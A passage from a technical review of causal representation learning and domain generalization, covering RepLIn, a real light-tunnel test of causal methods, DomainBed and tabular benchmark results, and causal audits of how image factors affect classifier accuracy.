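L_pred is the ordinary prediction loss. L_dep measures the statistical dependence between F_A and F_B, and applies only to the interventional examples, where A and B are independent. When B has several causes, L_dep sums the dependence between F_B and each cause's features. A network could lower L_dep by learning features that carry no useful information, so L_self rewards each feature for depending on its own label.

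A linear version shows why ordinary training is not enough. Let the inputs be A + U_A and B + U_B, where A and both noise terms have variance 1, and let B equal A except under intervention. When 1% of the training data are interventional, least squares predicts A by giving the two inputs almost equal weights, 0.34 and 0.33. Its mean squared error is 0.33 when B equals A, but 0.77 when an intervention sets B independently with variance 1. The best predictor that uses only the first input has an error of 0.5 in both cases, so, as in the two-feature example, the more robust predictor is less accurate in the training domain.

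Penalizing dependence alone does not guarantee this predictor, because F_A could use only the second input and F_B only the first. Sreekumar and Boddeti derive a share of interventional data at which this swap has a higher training loss than the correct assignment. In the linear example, one third is enough, though a smaller share may also work.

They tested RepLIn on an artificial dataset called Windmill, in which A determines which blade of a windmill a point lies on and B determines its distance from the centre. The blades are bent, so B is easier than A to read from a point's position. The table gives the percentage accuracy in predicting A when B is independent of A. "Resampled" means training gives interventional and observational examples equal weight. GroupDRO minimizes the loss of the worst group.

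| Method | β = 50% | β = 10% | β = 5% | β = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.9 | 62.8 | 59.5 | 60.2 |
| ERM, resampled | 73.7 | 73.6 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| IRMv1 | 78.2 | 78.6 | 76.3 | 71.8 |
| GroupDRO | 80.1 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 71.9 |
| RepLIn | 87.9 | 83.2 | 73.6 | 67.5 |
| RepLIn, resampled | 88.5 | 87.9 | 86.4 | 78.4 |

Because A equals 1 in 60% of cases, ERM with little interventional data does about as well as always guessing 1. The resampled version of RepLIn beats every baseline at every β, as Sreekumar and Boddeti write, but without resampling RepLIn does worse than IRMv1 and GroupDRO when β is 5% or 1%. GroupDRO loses a smaller fraction of its accuracy under intervention than resampled RepLIn when β is 5% or more, but its accuracy without intervention is lower.

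When detecting smiles in photographs of faces, resampled RepLIn reduced the relative drop in accuracy by 4% to 7% compared with resampled ERM. It also reduced the drop when detecting toxic comments. For both tests, Sreekumar and Boddeti selected existing photographs and comments so that two labels were linked in one part of the data and independent in the other, instead of intervening physically.

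A test with five causally related variables suggests that RepLIn needs more interventional data as the graph grows. With β = 50%, RepLIn raised accuracy on one variable from 79.7% to 95.4% under one intervention. With β = 10%, it did slightly worse than resampled ERM in five of six comparisons. RepLIn also requires knowing which variable each intervention changed and that variable's direct causes, so it does not solve the harder problem of discovering unlabelled variables.

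### A test with real light

Testing whether a method has found the right variables requires knowing what those variables are, so most tests use simulated data, often generated to fit the method's own assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead built a physical system to test methods on.

The apparatus is a light tunnel with a lamp at one end and a camera behind two rotating polarizers. The experimenters set five inputs, which are the true latent variables: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs, and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the polarizers. The polarizers dim the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) plus a small constant, and reflections from their frames show the angle of each one. Other sensors measure light intensity at three positions, the lamp's electric current and the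 two angles. A network trained with the true inputs as labels could recover all five from the images, so the images contain the necessary information.

Gamella and colleagues also built a simulator that produces similar images and sensor readings without noise. They tested one method from each of three families.

**Contrastive learning from interventions.** The method of Buchholz and colleagues trains a network to tell interventional images from ordinary ones. Its estimate of the log-odds that an image comes from intervention i must have the form

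αᵢ − βᵢhᵢ² + γᵢhᵢ + (wᵢ·h)²,

where h is the vector of estimated latent variables. The last term comes from the mechanism that the intervention removes, and the others come from the noise that replaces it. A network can match the true log-odds exactly only if h contains the right variables, and the weights wᵢ then give the causal graph. On Buchholz and colleagues' own nonlinear synthetic data, the method had an MCC of 0.93 to 0.99.

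In the tunnel, Gamella and colleagues drew the inputs from a linear model with normal noise and intervened on each input in turn, as the method requires. They collected 10,000 images with no intervention and 10,000 for each of the five interventions. The MCC was 0.891 on simulated images and 0.285 on real ones. The estimated graph differed from the true one by 2 edges on simulated images and by an average of 7.6 on real ones. On the real images, five runs from different random starting points gave very different graphs. Since the main difference between the two datasets is the noise in the real images, Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing process.

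**Multiple views.** The second method received the images and the other sensor readings as separate views, along with which inputs each pair of views shared. It recovered the three colours from the images paired with the current and light sensors. It failed to recover either polarizer angle from the images paired with that angle's sensor, even though the sensor reading is almost identical to the angle. The sensor's encoder learned the angle, but the image encoder did not. A supervised network with the same architecture could learn it, so the training objective seems to be the cause.

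CITRIS received time series of images and a record of which input the experimenters changed at each step. Ideally, each group of learned features would predict its own input with an R² of 1 and every other input with an R² of 0. The average R² for the right input was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data, while the highest for a wrong input was above 0.6 on both.

Gamella and colleagues consider only failure on this test informative, because a method that fails on such a simple and tightly controlled system will probably fail on more complex ones, while a method that succeeds may still fail elsewhere. Success would also not be evidence that real causal variables follow the assumed causal model, because the experimenters generated the inputs to fit it.

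The contrastive method worked on simulated images, which suggests that the real mixing process caused its failure on real ones. The other two methods performed about the same on real and simulated data, so their failures could come from the architecture, the optimization or the amount of data. Gamella and colleagues tried many training settings and consulted the developers of the first two methods, but they tested only one method per family and favoured those with public code.

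Realistic simulations give similar results. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) rendered physical scenes, such as a ball on a slope, from known causal variables. A supervised network had an average MCC of 0.99 on three kinds of image, while four causal methods scored between 0.26 and 0.58. Five methods for video scored at most 0.25. The scenes violated some of the methods' assumptions. For example, one method needs more domains than the scenes had, and its score improved when Chen and colleagues generated enough.

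Features with low MCC scores can still contain nearly all the information about the true variables. One contrastive method in *CausalVerse* had an average MCC of 0.43 but an R² of 0.97, so its features lost little information but did not separate the variables. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern on this benchmark, with R² of 0.92 and 0.94 for contrastive training and MCC scores of 0.36 and 0.62. Such features may be good enough for prediction in the training domain, but a predictor that must ignore one unstable variable first has to separate it from the others.

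### Does robustness require a causal model?

A network might learn causal variables while becoming robust, even if current methods recover them poorly. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that it must do so under certain conditions. Their agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. Its regret is the difference between the highest achievable expected utility and its own. The agent knows which intervention has taken place but cannot retrain afterwards.

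A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to 0 or adding 1. A mixture applies different local interventions with chosen probabilities. By the theorem, if the agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that influence the utility, including those the agent never observes.

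An agent's decisions can reveal causal relationships. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for correctly guessing a binary variable Y without observing any variables. With probability q we set X to 0, and otherwise we set Y to 1. Let p be the probability that Y = 1 when X is set to 0. The overall probability that Y = 1 is then 1 − q(1 − p), so the best guess switches from 1 to 0 when q(1 − p) reaches one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, p must be 0.2. If we repeat the test with X set to 1 and the agent switches at q = 0.833, the probability that Y = 1 when X is set to 1 must be 0.4. We can therefore infer from the agent's guesses alone that changing X from 0 to 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 from 0.2 to 0.4.

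From an agent with regret δ, we can recover an approximate causal model, whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. With a regret of up to 0.1, the agent in the example could switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, so our estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.27. We may then miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

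The theorem rests on several further assumptions:

- The variables have finitely many values and include all common causes.
- The utility function is known.
- The best decision depends on the distribution of the environment. Otherwise one fixed decision could be best everywhere.
- The agent's decision does not change the variables that affect its utility. This fits classification, but not a robot that moves objects. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect their environment.

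Even then, the theorem has exceptions for finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

The agent "has learned" a causal model in the sense that somebody could calculate the model from its decisions. The theorem does not imply that a network stores the model in a recognizable form, or that any training method will produce it. It does imply that if the training data do not determine whether X causes Y or Y causes X, no algorithm can guarantee low regret under all these interventions using those data alone.

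The premise is very demanding. *General agents contain world models* (2025) remarks that assuming low regret under interventions amounts to assuming a causal model from the start. Low regret is also stricter than stable accuracy. In the two-feature example, the causal predictor is perfectly stable but has a regret of 0.5 in every domain, because an agent that knows the calibration error can correct for it.

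Success on a few shifts is far from enough to satisfy the premise. Suppose we test the guessing agent only with X set to 0 and with X set to 1, without mixing in any other intervention. It guesses 0 both times and has zero regret, since the probabilities that Y = 1 are 0.2 and 0.4. But the same guesses would be best for any two probabilities below one half, including two equal ones, which would mean X has no effect on Y. An agent that always guesses 0 would pass both tests without any information about X. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to a smaller set of shifts to still require some causal knowledge, but their theorems do not establish how much.

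## Do causal methods predict better in new domains?

On most public benchmarks, causal methods do not predict better in new domains. When researchers train on some domains and test on one they held back, empirical risk minimization (ERM) with all available features usually predicts about as well as methods designed around invariance, and sometimes better. How much this counts against the causal approach depends on which shifts the benchmarks contain.

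### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty methods for predicting in unseen domains, but had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and different amounts of tuning. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) ran the same tests on ERM and eight specialized methods, including IRM. Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets with several domains each. For every method and held-out domain, they tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, which are choices such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

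ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy in the held-out domains and IRM 66.0%. The best method, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains, reached 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared ERM with the best earlier results on four datasets, and ERM did better on all four, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home. They credit a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning. This suggests that earlier papers had compared their methods with a weak version of ERM.

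### Choosing hyperparameters on the test domain

Each run trains 20 networks, one per setting. The averages above use the network from each run with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. Choosing by accuracy on examples from the test domain instead raised ERM's average to 68.9% and IRM's to 69.2%, so IRM moved from one point behind ERM to slightly ahead.

The whole advantage came from Colored MNIST, where IRM rose from 51.8% to 70.2% and ERM only from 52.0% to 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM still trailed ERM by an average of 1.8 points. In the hardest version of the Colored MNIST task, colour predicts the label better than shape does in training but is usually wrong in the test domain. A network that relies on colour scores 85% on held-out examples from the training domains and 10% in the test domain, while one that relies on shape scores 75% on both.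 Choosing by training-domain accuracy will therefore discard any of IRM's 20 networks that ignore colour.

The higher scores are inflated because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the network using labels from the new domain, which nobody has when a network must work there without further data. Lucky samples do not explain the scores, because they measured final accuracy on different examples from those they used to choose the network. A paper that tunes its own method with labels from the new domain but tunes its baselines on training domains gives its method an unfair advantage.

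Selecting models using data from the training domains favours networks that rely on whatever correlations those domains share. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that training checkpoints with high validation accuracy often did badly on the test set, and attributes this to spurious correlations in the validation data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete.

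### Benchmarks since DomainBed

Results were similar six years later for networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ERM with eight methods designed for such data, using 7,402 networks and choosing hyperparameters on training domains. None of the eight is among the causal methods described above, but they too were meant to improve on ERM. In sentiment analysis, the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%.

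Some gains over ERM were larger than the marginal ones Dong and colleagues describe. In diagnosing motor faults, the best method scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. On video, sound and motion data from kitchens, the scores were 68.1% and 63.0%. The gains were unreliable, though. MBCD led two of the four comparisons on the kitchen data but came last in fault diagnosis, behind ERM. Networks trained on the target domain scored 99.9% in fault diagnosis, so the signals contained far more usable information than any of the methods extracted.

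Gains are larger when the benchmark contains a strong spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports an improvement of 38.9% over ERM. That method also used a few unlabelled images from the target domain, which DomainBed does not allow. Some competing methods with the same access did worse than ERM.

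In *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026) use data only from the training domains and assume that the mechanism that generates the label stays fixed while the distribution of a hidden common cause changes. They train a classifier against an adversary that searches for the worst distribution consistent with this assumption and the training data. On Colored MNIST with the colours reversed, the classifier reached 76% accuracy, about the highest possible from shape alone, while ERM, IRM and V-REx fell to about 10%. On PACS and Office-Home, where they consider the assumption only approximate, they describe the method as competitive.

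### Sixteen tabular tasks

Researchers can try to list the causal features in a table of named variables and train on only those, which they can't simply do with images. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, therefore used tabular data to test the features instead of a particular algorithm. They took 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and sorted the features by causal role after reading the research literature and consulting a medical practitioner.

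They classed a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects the feature. The larger "arguably causal" set adds features that may affect the target, including those that the target may also affect. They applied the same strict standard to anti-causal features, in the opposite direction.

In the diabetes task, the causal features are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Weight, diet, exercise and income are arguably causal, because they influence the risk of diabetes but a diagnosis can also change them. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and past strokes are anti-causal. The table shows how many features each set had in seven of the tasks. The arguably causal set includes the causal one.

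| Task | Domains differ in | All | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Hypertension | Body mass index | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Income | US region | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | Education | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | US region | 54 | 36 | 8 | 0 |
| Hospital mortality | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | 0 |
| Correct answers by students | School | 15 | 13 | 9 | 0 |

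For each set of features, they trained many kinds of model, including boosted trees and neural networks, with 50 hyperparameter settings per kind. They chose the settings using data from the training domains, then measured accuracy in both those domains and the new one.

In all 16 tasks, models trained on all features had the highest accuracy in both the training domain and the new domain, within error bars, and models trained on the arguably causal features did at least as well as those trained on only the causal ones. In 7 tasks, the models trained on only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label for everyone.

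Causal predictors did not lose less accuracy between domains, although invariance is supposed to provide this benefit. In 7 tasks, models using all features lost significantly less accuracy than those using causal features. The causal features did better in one task, hospital mortality, because the model using them always predicted the most common label. Models using all features and models using arguably causal features had indistinguishable losses in accuracy in 15 of the 16 tasks.

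The results for anti-causal features are the hardest to reconcile with the theory. In the five tasks with such features, models using only those features did no better than a constant prediction in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding these features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. Features that are neither causes nor effects could also help. For example, removing marital status lowered accuracy when predicting income in New England from data on other regions. Nastl and Hardt found no research showing that marriage affects income directly, but both reflect a person's social and economic position.

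Eight tasks had enough training domains to test IRM, V-REx and three other causal methods. None of the five methods beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that search for causes in the data did no better. Invariant causal prediction returned a set of causes in only one of the six tasks where it could run. The PC algorithm, a classic search procedure, identified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, whereas Nastl and Hardt, drawing on medical research, treat diabetes as a cause of high blood pressure.

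Nastl and Hardt also checked whether misclassifying a few features could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. The only subsets that significantly beat the full set came from the task of predicting whether students solve a problem, and all of them omitted the skill being tested, such as rounding. The skill is clearly a cause of success, but the mix of skills differed a lot between the training and test schools. Nastl and Hardt don't explain this result. The training data may have contained too few examples of the skills common in the test schools, since even a causal feature helps little at values that are rare in training.

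### How much the tabular results show

Nastl and Hardt say that their findings are consistent with the theory but show that its assumptions rarely hold in data like these. The argument for causal predictors assumes, for example, that the variable defining the domains does not directly affect the label. The hypertension task violates this assumption, because its held-out domain consists of people classed as overweight or obese, and Nastl and Hardt list obesity as a risk factor for hypertension. Effects can also differ between places for reasons nobody recorded. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved learning in Tennessee but much less in California.

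The recorded features may also omit important causes. In the hospital task, the five causal features are age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, which leave out nearly everything about why a patient is in intensive care. A poor result from these five is weak evidence against a predictor that uses all the causes. The arguably causal set, which has 1,445 features in this task, is a fairer test, and it did not beat the full set either. But it also includes effects of the target, so it isn't the set of direct causes that the theory describes.

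A third reply is that the shifts were too mild. Nastl and Hardt simulated data with known causes and effects and applied increasingly large shifts. Causal features gave the best accuracy in the new domain only when the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal features. Similarly, in the two-feature example, the causal predictor does better only when the calibration error exceeds 1.41. The minimax guarantee also concerns the worst domain in a family, and one held-out domain per task is unlikely to be the worst.

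These replies defend the theory better than its practical use. Someone who wants to predict income in another region faces shifts like those in the study, so the results favour using every feature. Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why ERM so often performs better in practice. The training domains usually don't provide enough information to identify the invariant features, and those features may predict weakly.

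Nastl and Hardt offer an explanation. If the domains contain the same kinds of case in different proportions, the best classifier in one domain is also the best in the others, whatever the causal graph. This holds when P(Y|X) is stable, but Liu and colleagues found that it changed in many of the large drops in performance on tabular data. Even then, the most accurate classifier can stay the same if the most likely label for each case doesn't change. If a person's chance of a high income falls from 90% to 60% in a new region, the classifier makes more mistakes, but "high" is still the best guess.

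The study does point to cases where causal knowledge might matter. In one, researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. In the hospital records, patients with asthma were less likely to die than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this association would recommend home treatment for patients with asthma, even though their lower death rate depended on intensive care.

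### Benchmarks without harmful shifts

A benchmark rewards a network for ignoring a spurious correlation only if relying on that correlation lowers accuracy in the test domain. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks don't meet this condition. They look for a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models that are more accurate in the training domain are also more accurate in the test domain.

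The two-feature example shows why this pattern matters. Take three predictors of the form X₁ + w(X₂ − X₁), which rely on the unstable instrument to different degrees:

| Weight on X₂ | Training error | Error at d = 0.5 | Error at d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 2.75 |

At d = 0.5, the predictors rank as they did in training, so a benchmark with this shift would favour the one that relies most on the instrument. At d = 3, the ranking reverses. Both benchmarks shift X₂, but only the second can show the benefit of ignoring it. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals such reliance, and show that the accuracy-on-the-line correlation then disappears.

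They examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, another benchmark collection, and found that most still show the pattern. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already noted that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably not how images relate to labels. ERM's success on DomainBed is therefore good evidence that it handles changes of style, such as from photographs to sketches, but poor evidence that it handles spurious correlations that reverse.

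Such correlations occur in practice. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a dataset of lung images in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

If researchers keep only the benchmarks where accuracy in the training domains does not predict accuracy elsewhere, they keep those where ERM is most likely to fail. This is a sensible way to test whether a method removes spurious correlations, but it doesn't measure how often users will meet such shifts. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which at least ensures that the shift really happened.

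Averages can also hide harmful correlations. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher training-domain accuracy did worse. Some of the groups they found contained over half of the test set. For example, chest X-ray models with better overall results did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity, according to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. Such a search could find some groups by chance, so those with a recognizable medical meaning are the most convincing.

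### When several attributes shift at once

Real domains often differ in more than one way. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) combines two standard tests by changing both the colour and the rotation of handwritten digits. Colour depends on the label more strongly in some domains than in others, while rotation is independent of the label.

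Colour and rotation call for different training penalties. For rotation, the penalty should make features independent of the attribute across all digits. For colour, it should require independence only among digits with the same label. If most digits of one class are red, a good shape feature will correlate with redness because both correlate with the class, so a penalty that forced features to be independent of colour across all digits would discourage the use of shape.

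Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence requirement is valid for every kind of relation between an attribute and the label, so any method that always imposes the same one must fail on some dataset. This may partly explain why no method wins consistently across benchmarks. In their method, CACM, the user specifies how each attribute relates to the label, and the method applies the matching penalties. The table shows percentage accuracy in the test domain, where guessing would score 50% and the best possible score is 75%.

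| Method | Colour shifts | Rotation shifts | Both shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 61.9 | 25.2 |
| IRM | 50.0 | 61.2 | 39.6 |
| V-REx | 30.3 | 62.1 | 23.3 |
| CACM | 70.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 |

Of the 16 methods tested, only CACM exceeded 50% when both attributes shifted, and only slightly. On photographs of toys whose lighting was linked to the type of toy, it scored 85.4% with the correct penalty and between 72.7% and 79.7% with three incorrect ones. Only the penalty changed, so this is the most direct evidence that the causal structure itself matters.

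The comparison with other methods is harder to interpret. CACM used labels for attributes such as colour and lighting, and the user's knowledge of how those attributes arise, so part of its lead reflects extra information. Kaur and colleagues also chose hyperparameters for every method using data from the test distribution. Their figures therefore show what the methods can achieve with well-informed settings, and a user without such data should not expect to match them.

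### With a few labelled cases

Kostin and colleagues' rule for choosing between two linear predictors with a few labelled cases also applies to longer lists of candidates. Causal knowledge is used to list feature sets that may be invariant. One trains a predictor for each set on the plentiful data from the old domain, then uses the n labelled cases from the new domain to choose among the predictors or combine them.

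This works if the error of the best candidate in the new domain is lower than that of every other by a margin of roughly

log(number of candidates) / n.

There must also be enough data from the old domain to estimate each predictor well, and the inputs in the two domains must not differ too much. If the margin is smaller than this, no procedure can reliably match the better candidate, even with unlimited data from the old domain.

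For example, suppose doctors know the causes of a disease but are unsure whether each of three symptoms is stable. Including or excluding each symptom gives 2³ = 8 candidate sets. The required margin is about log(8)/100, or 0.02, with 100 labelled cases and about 0.10 with 20. A margin of 0.0625, as in the two-feature example at a calibration error of 1.5, would be enough with 100 cases but not with 20. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates because the theory leaves out constant factors.

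The margin also depends on the selection method. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled cases may require a margin of about √(log(8)/100), or 0.14. That is seven times the margin Kostin and colleagues reach by combining candidates and repeatedly narrowing the list.

More uncertainty about the graph raises the required margin by a fairly small amount. With ten doubtful symptoms instead of three, there are 1,024 candidates, but the margin required for 100 cases rises only from 0.02 to 0.07. The distance between candidates matters more, and Kostin and colleagues show that large shifts produce large margins in linear models.

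## Measuring which factors change accuracy, using a causal graph

When accuracy falls in a new hospital, the scanner, the exposure settings and the patients may all have changed. The shift gap measures the total loss but doesn't divide it among these factors. To divide it, an experimenter has to change one factor and measure the effect on accuracy, or estimate what the effect would be.

### One corruption at a time

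The simplest test of this kind uses software to corrupt ordinary photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images. These include noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of the validation set, each with a single corruption. The software doesn't change the scene or the label, so any change in accuracy is an effect of the corruption.

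Some corruptions are harder to cope with than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. If E(s, c) is the error rate at severity s of corruption c, the corruption error of a network f is

CE_c(f) = Σₛ E_f(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 types. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, scored 76.7%, so it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. On clean images it made 55% as many (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative version, which subtracts the clean error rate from every term. By that measure, robustness had not improved from AlexNet to ResNet and may have declined.

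These corruptions are out-of-distribution only for a network that was not trained on them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that training sets collected from the web already contain many blurred and compressed pictures. They built a replacement benchmark with six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles of other photographs.

Real distortions also occur together, a problem that new distortions don't solve. In dim light, a photographer can use a wider aperture, which blurs whatever is out of focus; a longer exposure, which blurs motion; or a higher ISO (the sensor's sensitivity), which adds noise. A single photograph may have all three defects. Drenkow and colleagues therefore propose auditing a network's sensitivity to the causes of distortion, such as light and camera settings, using images in which these causes vary together.

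Existing image-quality scores are weak predictors of when a network will fail, although an overall score would be a simpler alternative. Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics*, tested four such scores on ImageNet-C. When they used a score to predict whether a network would classify an image correctly, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.60.

### The steps of the audit

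1. Draw a causal graph of the imaging factors. These may belong to the environment, the sensor or later processing, three stages that the earlier review by Drenkow and colleagues distinguishes. If a camera raises its ISO in the dark, the graph has an arrow from light to ISO. The factors determine the image, the image determines the network's prediction, and the prediction and the label determine the performance measure M, here whether the prediction is correct.
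2. Choose a factor V and two of its values, v and v′. The quantity to estimate is the average causal effect (ACE) on M of changing V from v to v′.
3. Use the graph to find the adjustment variables W, which are the factors to hold fixed so that other causes do not distort the comparison. The direct causes of V are always a sufficient set if someone has recorded them all.
4. Fit a model μ(w, v) that predicts M from W and V. Drenkow and colleagues used a random forest, which averages many decision trees.
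5. For each of the n images, keep W as recorded, predict M with V set to v′ and then to v, and average the differences:

ACE ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [μ(wᵢ, v′) − μ(wᵢ, v)].

The network under test classifies an existing collection of photographs once. The rest of the calculation uses only the factors recorded for each photograph and whether each prediction was correct, so nobody has to take new photographs.

### An invented example

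Suppose a network has classified 1,000 photographs with the following results. The numbers are invented.

| Light | ISO | Photographs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Low | 400 | 90% |
| Bright | High | 100 | 86% |
| Dim | Low | 100 | 60% |
| Dim | High | 400 | 68% |

A high ISO adds noise, which lowers accuracy by 4 points in bright light. In dim light it also brightens a dark picture, and accuracy rises by 8 points.

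The naive comparison ignores the light. The network is right on 84% of the low-ISO photographs and 71.6% of the high-ISO ones, so a high ISO appears to cost 12.4 points. But most of the high-ISO photographs are dim, and dim photographs are harder at either setting. Light affects both ISO and accuracy, so it belongs in the adjustment set. Half of all the photographs are bright and half are dim, which gives

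ACE = 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 8 = +2 points.

On average, a high ISO improves accuracy slightly, but the effect depends on the share of photographs that are dim. If only 20% were dim, the ACE would be −1.6.

Light has no causes in this graph, so estimating its effect requires no adjustment. Accuracy is 89.2% in bright light and 66.4% in dim light, so the ACE is −22.8 points. This is a total effect because the camera still chooses the ISO by its usual rule under do(light = dim), and that rule compensates for some of the darkness. With the ISO fixed at low, dim light would lower accuracy by 30 points. The same network may therefore lose more accuracy in dim light with one camera than with another.

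The calculation also needs photographs in every row of the table. If the camera always chose a high ISO in dim light, the data could not show how a low ISO performs there. A random forest would still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating.

### Confounding in real evaluations

Evaluators can also adjust by matching cases. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a network that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. They then selected healthy cases that resembled the fracture cases. Matching on patient characteristics, such as age and a recent fall, reduced the AUC to 0.67. Also matching on hospital variables, such as the scanner model and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority, reduced it to 0.52, which is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.77 on a random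 subset of about the same size, so the smaller test set did not cause the drop. Another team's hip-fracture network kept an AUC of 0.99 after matching, though fewer variables were available for matching.

The right adjustment depends on the causal graph. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) studies comparisons between groups of patients. If the groups differ only by covariate shift, a network given only the input X performs equally well across groups on cases with the same X. If they differ only by label shift, it performs equally well across groups on cases with the same label.

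For example, suppose a network detects 80% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 95% of healthy patients at two hospitals. Its accuracy is 89.9% at the hospital where 34.2% of patients have pneumonia and 94.8% at the one where 1.2% do. Comparing the hospitals separately for sick and healthy patients removes this difference. If the disease also looks different at the two hospitals, a difference will generally remain. Pfohl and colleagues add that such comparisons can be invalid when cases were selected for the data in a biased way, unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about that bias.

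Sometimes two factors vary together so closely that no adjustment can separate them. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial cancer-detection system on 22,673 screening mammograms from three devices. After adjustment for age, breast density and other characteristics of the women, the system's average suspicion score was 6.4 on the Philips device, 16.6 on the Siemens and 15.8 on the GE. With the same threshold for all three devices, it flagged 65.7% of the cancers on the Philips device and 90.5% on each of the other two. But each of the six screening sites used one device at a time, and only one site changed its device during the study, so some of the difference could come from the sites rather than the devices.

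### Ten simulated domains

To check the audit's estimates, Drenkow and colleagues built artificial domains where they could obtain the true effects. They generated ten random graphs, each with five factors chosen from ten types of image corruption. Each pair of factors had a 50% chance of being linked by an arrow. A factor's value was the corruption's severity, from 0 to 2, and an arrow meant that one corruption's severity influenced another's. For each graph, they produced 50,000 images, applying the corruptions one after another.

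In the first graph, for instance, estimating the effect of Gaussian blur requires no adjustment. Estimating the effect of impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured pixels over the image, requires adjusting for blur. Estimating the effect of shot noise, which imitates the graininess of low light, requires adjusting for blur and impulse noise.

To find the true effect of a factor, they set its severity to 0 in one new set of images and to 1 in another, resampled the other severities according to the graph, and compared accuracy. They did this for three networks trained only on clean images. The audit's estimates were off by an average of 0.76 percentage points for ResNet-50, 0.79 for Swin-B and 0.91 for ConvNeXt-B.

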